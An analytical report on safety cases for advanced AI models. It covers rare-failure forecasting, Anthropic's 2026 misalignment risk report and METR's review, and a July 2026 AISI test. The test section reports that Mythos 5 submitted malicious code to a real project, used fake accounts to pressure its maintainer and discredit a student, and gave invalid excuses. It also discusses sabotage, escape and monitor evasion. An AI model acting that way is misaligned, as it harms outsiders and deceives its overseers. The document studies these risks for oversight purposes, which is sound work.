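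Developers can also release a system in stages. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an aircraft maker may need assurance for only 10⁵ flight hours in the first year, and with the tenfold gain, 10⁴ hours of testing would support that. A first year without failures then supports a longer second stage. A model that has handled a million test queries without failure could reach a year's traffic of 365 billion queries in six such stages. Koopman objects that staged release exposes the earliest users to the most risk, though he accepts it where prior confidence is justified.

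The stages build on one another only if the system and its use stay much the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth after a change. In its example, a driverless vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, and adding more old evidence beyond that makes little difference.

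### Forecasting the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, try to get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a bad answer to it. A normal test records only whether the answer was bad. If a query gets 999 refusals and one dangerous answer in a thousand attempts, its elicitation probability is about 0.001, although a single attempt would almost certainly have looked safe.

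A few queries usually account for much of the risk, so the forecast depends on how quickly the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend a straight line through them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a line. In this theory, the tails of very different distributions tend towards a few standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this plot.

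The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| How rare the query is | Its elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

When the chance of a bad answer is written as a power of ten, its exponent halves each time the queries become ten times rarer. If the worst of 1,000 test queries had a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of getting a bad answer, the predicted chance for the worst of 100,000 queries would be 1 in 10 (10⁻¹).

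Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among all the queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one, because small chances add up over many queries.

In the first set of experiments, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, trying to get another model to give harmful information. The second set used multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy important data elsewhere. For these, the researchers generated about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 queries. The table shows the average factor by which the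 forecasts were off, alongside the same figure for a simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the most dangerous.

| Forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | 6 times | 4,500 times |
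| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer | 20 times | 300 times |
| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned action | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

If a forecast of one in 10,000 is off by a factor of 50, the true figure might be one in 200 or one in 500,000. Longer tests helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases. Their method underestimated the highest risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method. For a safety case, the rate of underestimates matters more than the average error, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

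Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the keyword appearing were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5. The forecasts were also correct in 75 per cent of the cases where a later query produced the keyword more than half the time but no test query had.

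The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a million test queries to a year's traffic of 365 billion would cover between five and six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they would need to generate billions of queries to check. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show whether the method works when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

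### Estimating rates that nobody can sample

An alternative is to estimate a very low probability directly. Wu and Hilton tried this on three small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). For eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, they asked how often a model would rank a particular next token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely. By running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, they found tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then tested whether four methods could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the events to occur even once.

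Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the test and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a model fails on a tenth of the inputs that contain a certain word and on no others, and the word appears in one input in a million. The failure rate is 10⁻⁷. A tester can generate 1,000 inputs, half of them containing the word, and see about 50 failures. The word is 500,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, so the tester divides the observed failure rate of 5 per cent by 500,000 and gets 10⁻⁷.

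The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary inputs to the extreme values that would produce the rare token, so they do not need to find a failing input. One splits each internal state into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them across samples, which turns 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a failing input may be practically impossible to find. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function (a program that scrambles data irreversibly) produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate. Their experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, which are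 very different from a long conversation or a plan that an AI agent carries out.

Several papers from 2026 continue this work:

- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁸ could be eight steps of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure. It also reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no failing input for the rarest targets, and so returns an estimate of zero.
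- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's possible answers to it would be failures, by sampling from a distribution in which failures are more common.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically move effort towards half-written answers that look likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity.

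Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate without any visible sign. If half of a model's failures are of a type that the altered distribution never produces, the estimate will be half the true rate, however many samples the tester takes. If the altered distribution produces that type very rarely, a single sample may dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits this second problem by drawing some samples from the original distribution. If a tenth of all samples come from it, no failure can count for more than ten times its normal weight. But a type of failure that is rare in the original distribution may still be missing from the samples.

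### Two models with the same failure rate

These methods all estimate how often a failure occurs, either for an assumed mix of queries or for one fixed prompt. They do not measure how small a change to the prompt or setting would cause the failure.

Suppose model A recommends a dangerous dose of a certain drug whenever the user's question contains a particular typing error. One query in a million is about the drug, and one in a hundred of those contains the error, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁸. Model B gives equally dangerous advice only when eight unrelated features of the prompt coincide. Each feature occurs independently in one query in ten, so model B's failure rate is also 10⁻⁸. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would not distinguish the two models. But everyone who asks model A about the drug is one typing error away from dangerous advice, while a typical query to model B lacks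 about seven of the eight features.

The difference matters when the use changes. If a hospital puts model A into an app where one query in ten is about the drug, the failure rate rises to one in a thousand, 100,000 times the rate in the test. Model B's failure rate stays the same unless the app happens to make several of model B's eight features more common. Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift as a main reason to care about rare outputs. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a very broad mix of inputs that gives some weight to anything the model might meet in use. Such an estimate could reveal a failure that the ordinary mix hides, but it would not measure how near the failure is to ordinary use.

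Elicitation probabilities measure one kind of closeness. If a query got a safe answer but had a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous one, different random sampling could easily have caused a failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to gauge how close the model is to unwanted behaviour. This would not help with model A if a correctly spelled question has almost no chance of getting the dangerous answer.

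To find failures like model A's, a developer would have to start from ordinary prompts, change them a little at a time, and record the smallest change that causes a failure. The changes could be typing errors, different wording, a new system prompt or an extra tool. Importance sampling can help because it finds actual failures, and an engineer can work backwards from a failing prompt to the nearest ordinary one. Extrapolation from internal activity doesn't allow this, because it estimates the failure rate without producing an example. The number of edits is a crude measure of distance, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

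### Whether scale makes closeness irrelevant

Someone who cares only about frequency could reply that closeness adds nothing once a model answers a billion queries a day. On this view, some user will soon make any small change that causes a failure, so every close failure will become frequent, and a good estimate of frequency will include it.

This is right about model A. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, the chance of getting through a day without a failure is about one in 22,000.

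But the reply is false as a general claim, because a close failure can have any probability. Suppose a model fails only if a random number generator picks one particular value out of 10¹⁵. On every query, a slightly different draw would have caused the failure, just as a few balls falling differently would have set off the bomb in Pritchard's lottery example. Yet at a billion queries a day, the failure would happen about once in 2,700 years. Someone who weighs only frequency may accept that rate and conclude that closeness was a poor guide. They would be right if the odds were known for certain, as they are in a lottery.

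Queries are not always separate chances for a failure to occur, because many conditions are the same for every user at once. Suppose a company changes its system prompt ten times a year, and one change in a thousand makes the model give dangerous answers to 1 per cent of queries. Such a change will happen about once a century, however many people use the model. But if the model answers a billion queries a day, it will then give ten million dangerous answers in a day. Even a trillion queries without a failure under the present system prompt test only that one system prompt. Engineers would learn more by testing many slightly different prompts, as Jones and colleagues did with their multiple-choice questions.

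Some models also have few users. A model that helps run a chemical plant might make only a few hundred important decisions a year, so a close failure could go unseen for the plant's whole life and still be well worth preventing. If attackers are looking for a failure, how often it occurs depends as much on their effort and skill as on the model.

Even when a model receives enough queries to make a close failure frequent, the developer learns this from failures that have already happened. That may be acceptable if the model spoils ten recipes a day, but if a single failure could kill thousands of people, the developer has to address it in the safety case before the first query.

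## Anthropic's 2026 misalignment risk report and a test that caused real misconduct

Some developers now publish such arguments about their most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe as of 15 July. Its part on misalignment most resembles a safety case. A model is misaligned if it does not reliably act as its developers intend, for example if it ignores limits they have set.

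This part covers Mythos 5, which is available by invitation to organisations that work on cyber defence, and Model 2, an unreleased internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as low. In February it had rated this risk as very low for its earlier models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

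### What Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic worries that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use it to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later. The report lists eight ways this could happen. A model could weaken safety research by quietly holding back effort or by sabotaging particular projects. It could plant code or training data that would help later misaligned models. It could escape human control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. Or it could interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

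The argument has eight claims. In the table, "pervasive" misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment appears only on some inputs.

| | Claim | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence | Limited capability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed behaviour |
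| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Observed behaviour of these and earlier models |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Observed behaviour and limited capability |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment were pervasive | Monitoring |
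| 7 | The list of eight pathways is sufficient | A search for other pathways |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Difficulty and lack of motive |

In effect, Anthropic treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave, so the argument depends on the other two. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic is less sure that its safeguards would work, so the argument depends mostly on the first factor. Anthropic therefore rules out catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about, but not the misalignment itself, and considers it very unlikely that severe and pervasive misalignment exists unnoticed. The report gives these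 judgments in words, so a reviewer cannot compare them with a numerical limit such as 10⁻⁷ per year.

Claim 1 supports much of the rest. Anthropic has not seen its models carry out secret sabotage, but this is good evidence only if it would have noticed. Suppose a sound model always passes Anthropic's checks, while a severely misaligned model passes 5 per cent of the time if it cannot deceive them and 90 per cent of the time if it can. If Claim 1 is certainly true, a sound model is 20 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. If there is a one in ten chance that Claim 1 is false, a misaligned model's chance of passing is

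0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135,

and a sound model is only about seven times as likely to pass. Two-thirds of the misaligned model's chance of passing then comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong.

The monitoring argument has a similar weakness. Anthropic expects that a model would usually need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that monitors could see many of these, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitors have an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each attempt, they will miss fifty in a row only 0.5 per cent of the time. But if they cannot detect one style of sabotage, they will miss every attempt that uses it, just as one bug can crash two flight computers that run the same program.

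Anthropic has already overlooked an incident for a reason of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had left out. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This found the same four cases and no others that were similar or worse. The second scan is reassuring about incidents of that type, although a Claude model may share blind spots with the models it reviews. The fourth case also took seven months to find, which would be too late if a model had done something irreversible.

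### METR's review

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions before publication.

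Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

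If the risk in July really was low, Anthropic's verdict was true, but it was epistemically safe only if the same methods could not easily have produced a false one. If those methods would also have led Anthropic to rate the risk from a more dangerous model as low, Anthropic is like the inspector who relied on a stuck gauge to approve a pressure vessel that happened to be sound.

METR bases its belief on the model's limited capability, which may be a safer basis than Anthropic's. A model that cannot carry out a long, hidden plan cannot cause this kind of catastrophe whatever its inclinations, so a mistake about them would not make the verdict false. Anthropic also relies on limited capability, but combines it with evidence about behaviour that METR trusts less.

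But capability is hard to measure too. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on evidence that included past trends and some information from Anthropic. That inference is reasonable, but software tasks do not directly test whether a model can deceive its monitors.

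Whether METR's belief is epistemically safe also depends on which cases count. If only Mythos 5 and Model 2 count, it probably is, because training had already largely fixed what these models could do. Better prompts and tools might have got more out of them, but probably not enough to turn a low risk into a high one. If the next few models count too, the belief is much less safe, because a slightly later model might have the missing abilities and the same kind of report might still rate it low risk. A regulator needs to count these later models, even though a board that has to approve one model can leave them out.

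METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argued that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### What happens as models improve

A safety argument based on a model's limited capability stops holding once its successors become capable enough. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. At that pace, a capability margin that would have lasted a year would last about six months. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment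 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

The margin could also disappear suddenly. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change abruptly with scale, which nuclear engineers would call a cliff edge. Without gradual warning, a developer may discover only after training a model that it can evade its monitors.

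Once a lack of capability no longer limits the harm models can do, a verdict of "low" risk will have to rest on alignment tests and monitoring, and neither is yet strong enough to support it alone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, and hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

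An argument from capability can still be sound. Buhl and colleagues use one in their sketch of a safety case, arguing that the model could not cause mass deaths even if it tried. But the developer should say which capabilities would invalidate the argument, and test for them often enough to detect them in time.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what advanced models can do before and after companies release them. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did at the time, and that the model ran without the safeguards against hacking misuse that Anthropic puts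 on its generally available models.

In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding harmful code in software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

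SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas recognised the code as malicious and warned the maintainer. The model then used a second account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

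The attack therefore failed because two people outside the test were careful, though AISI had not planned for either to act as a safeguard. Similarly, the crew of the Lion Air flight before the fatal one happened to diagnose the fault.

Some features of the test made misconduct more likely. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up some tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution and pushing the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also had not told the models not to deceive outsiders, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. The faulty tasks don't fully explain the misconduct, though. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that an agent sometimes went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

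Misconduct occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions was probably between 11 and 35 per cent. Forecasts of rare behaviour are useful when a developer knows the conditions of use and has seen no failures. Here the failure was common, but nobody had considered the conditions dangerous enough to avoid.

### What happened when AISI replayed the scenario

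The model may have thought everything was part of the exercise, which would be a defence of its conduct. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI did not yet know when the agent had realised it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the scenario as a simulation with no real targets (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They ran Mythos 5 in it, studied its written reasoning, and separately asked it what the exercise allowed.

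Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

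If the model attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, telling it they were real should have reduced the attacks. It did not, which suggests that the model's reasoning was at least partly an excuse. The model may not have believed the correction, since a test can contain false statements about who is real. But when asked directly, it often said that real people were at risk, which it would have had reason to deny if it still believed the targets were simulated.

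In the replays, the model correctly concluded that its targets were simulated, but in July similar reasoning had led it to the same conclusion about real people. If we treat the model's conclusions as beliefs, those in the replays were true but not epistemically safe. A developer who scored the model only on whether it recognised simulations would give it full marks in the replays, although its way of telling simulated targets from real ones had already failed.

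For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "these accounts are part of the test" in a model's reasoning might dismiss a real attack.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

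The two explanations could imply very different attack rates in real use. Suppose a newer model realises in 80 per cent of replays that it is in a test and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20 per cent of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.2 × 20 per cent, or 4 per cent, about a fifth of the rate for Mythos 5 in July. If it seldom suspects a test in real use, its rate there would be close to 20 per cent under otherwise similar conditions, hardly an improvement on Mythos 5. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators would need scenarios that the model cannot distinguish from real work.

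### Whether the failure was close to ordinary use

The misconduct happened in a test, so it counts against a deployment only if something similar could easily happen in that deployment. Whether it could easily happen depends on which facts we hold fixed.

The failure looks fairly remote in Fable 5, the generally available sibling of Mythos 5, which has safeguards that AISI's test did not. A customer would have to give Fable 5 a hacking task with internet access, the safeguards would have to fail, and the model would have to target outsiders to finish the task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI's view that the test did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. AISI also saw no clear sign that models would behave this way outside testing.

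The failure looks close if we hold the model fixed and vary its surroundings. Customers receive a model with the same tendencies as the one AISI tested, and many of them may use it under some of the same conditions.

| Condition in the test | How ordinary use compares |
|---|---|
| Internet access | Many agents need it for their work |
| Cyber safeguards off | True of Mythos 5 as its invited customers receive it; not true of Fable 5 |
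| A hacking task | Unusual for most users; likely for some cyber-defence customers |
| No apparent solution | Common by accident, since people often set tasks that cannot be done as described |
| No instruction to leave outsiders alone | Probably the norm, since few people would think to write one |

Some of these conditions can also arise by mistake. In the four earlier incidents, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Developers also sometimes run models without filters for long periods. The Next Web reports that, over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Those were different filters and a different use, but a safety case should not assume that filters are off only in tests.

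An engineer might instead count the safeguards that would have to fail, as aircraft regulators do. Fable 5 has at least one more than there was in AISI's test. But the safeguards are not independent of the danger, because a cyber filter may be absent on the tasks where a model is most likely to attack somebody. An organisation that wants a model to look for security flaws has a reason to turn the filters off, and the same job gives the model hacking tools and targets. The second link on an aircraft does not disappear in this way on the flights that strain the first.

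The scope of a safety case can determine which comparison is relevant. A case for Fable 5, with its safeguards and ordinary customers, may treat the July failure as one that could happen only after another failure, but it then has to show that the safeguards work against this behaviour. A case for Mythos 5 in cyber defence cannot do this, because that product comes without those safeguards. A case for internal testing cannot do it either, and would have to rely on a network that blocks access to real systems or on people who watch the model in real time. AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its tests.

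As in the Cruise accident, how remote the failure seems depends on how broadly it is described. Few people would have predicted that a model would create fake accounts to pressure one particular maintainer. But "the model acts against outsiders to finish its task" describes the AISI incident and at least some of the others that AI companies have disclosed. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) mentions an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe. Failures of this broader type have already happened several times within a year, so it is hard to call them remote.

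The AISI incident bears on the evidence behind the *Risk Report*'s conclusion, because Claims 2, 3 and 4 rely on how the models have behaved. It does not refute the report, since it was not a catastrophe and an attack on an open-source project to solve an exercise fits none of the eight pathways. AISI disclosed the incident ten days before Anthropic published the report, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the incident was an open defeater when Anthropic rated the risk. The company did not publish its analysis of the incident until more than two months later, in October.

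### Checking the case for defeaters

An assessor might prefer not to depend on the developer to think of every defeater. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues propose a checklist of defeaters and a way to decide which ones to investigate first. Their main example is an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, the same kind of argument METR found most convincing for Mythos 5.

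A checklist is useful because many of the same doubts arise for different models. A reviewer can ask whether testers drew out the model's full capabilities, whether the model could have recognised the test, and whether the test conditions match those of use. The reviewer can also see which questions the developer skipped. But a checklist covers only doubts that somebody has had before, and the severity of the July misconduct surprised AISI.

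Anthropic's report lists four limitations that can serve as a short checklist. Evidence from the past few months is relevant to each.

| Limitation | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Models may be better at evading oversight than Anthropic believes | METR could not find an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with its software tasks |
| Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as last year |
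| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | Newer Claude models said more often that they were being tested |
| Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs of one exercise |

Each of these findings makes the corresponding doubt harder to accept as residual without further work, though none shows that the risk was high. The third has the widest effect, because the behavioural evidence for several claims would be weaker if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

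*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the way alignment researchers have adapted safety cases has serious limitations. It argues that they should learn more from established safety engineering, where engineers start from the hazards of a whole system in its setting and treat the behaviour of one component as only part of the analysis.

The July incident supports this whole-system approach. An analysis of the model alone would have missed the faulty tasks, the open network and the lack of real-time monitoring. Any of several changes to the system might have prevented the attack, even with an equally misaligned model. AISI accepts this and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. But alignment still matters. A network block can stop a model in a test, but a model that helps run a company needs access to real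 systems to be useful.

### An 80 per cent chance of being safe

Suppose a developer has good evidence that 80 per cent of models trained in a certain way are safe to deploy. It trains one such model and knows nothing else about it. The developer can be 80 per cent confident that the model is safe, but does not know that it is. The developer is in the same position as Lottie, who knows the odds of the lottery but has not seen the result.

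If a model gave dangerous answers to 20 per cent of queries, the developer would soon find out and could fix it. But if one model in five is dangerous and the developer deploys only one, having millions of users would not average out the risk, because they would all be using copies of the same model, with the same faults.

If dangerous models behave well in ordinary tests, more of those tests will add nothing, like more clean days in the control program's log. The developer needs a test that safe and dangerous models would answer differently. If every safe model passes a new test and only a tenth of the dangerous ones do, a pass raises the probability to

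0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.976.

Such a test also gives the developer better evidence about this particular model, because a dangerous model would probably have failed it. AISI's replays were useful in this way. AISI told the model that its target was real in order to distinguish a model that had misunderstood the exercise from one that would attack anyway.

A board that cares only about expected harm does not need to know that a model is safe if it has a well-founded probability of safety. If that probability is 97.6 per cent, the board should multiply the remaining 2.4 per cent by the harm and compare the result with the benefits. But nobody has a population of similar models from which to calculate the risk of misalignment, so a figure such as 80 per cent would mostly express an expert's judgment. One way to check whether that judgment has any basis is to ask what test would have exposed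 a dangerous model.

### Safety margins in the EU code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, addresses errors of this kind with a safety margin. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to set criteria in advance for when a systemic risk, such as a loss of human control over a model, is acceptable. When they apply these criteria, they must include a safety margin appropriate to the risk.

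The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that someone bypasses or turns off. Anthropic has reason to allow for all of these, including the accuracy of its own past assessments, which METR has criticised twice. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, even because the margin is only slightly too small, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead.

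Like the IAEA's standard for nuclear plants, the code gives no figure for the margin. A nuclear engineer can at least express a margin in metres of water, but a developer has no agreed unit for the distance between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause a catastrophe. The developer could measure the length of the tasks that a model completes, or its success rate at evading a monitor in tests, but nobody knows exactly where on either scale the danger begins.

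One practical substitute is an early warning threshold, a level of capability below the dangerous one at which the developer has to take further precautions. Anthropic has such a threshold for models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. An early warning is useful only if the developer acts while people still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, because by the time everyone agrees, the model may already be close to the dangerous level or past it.
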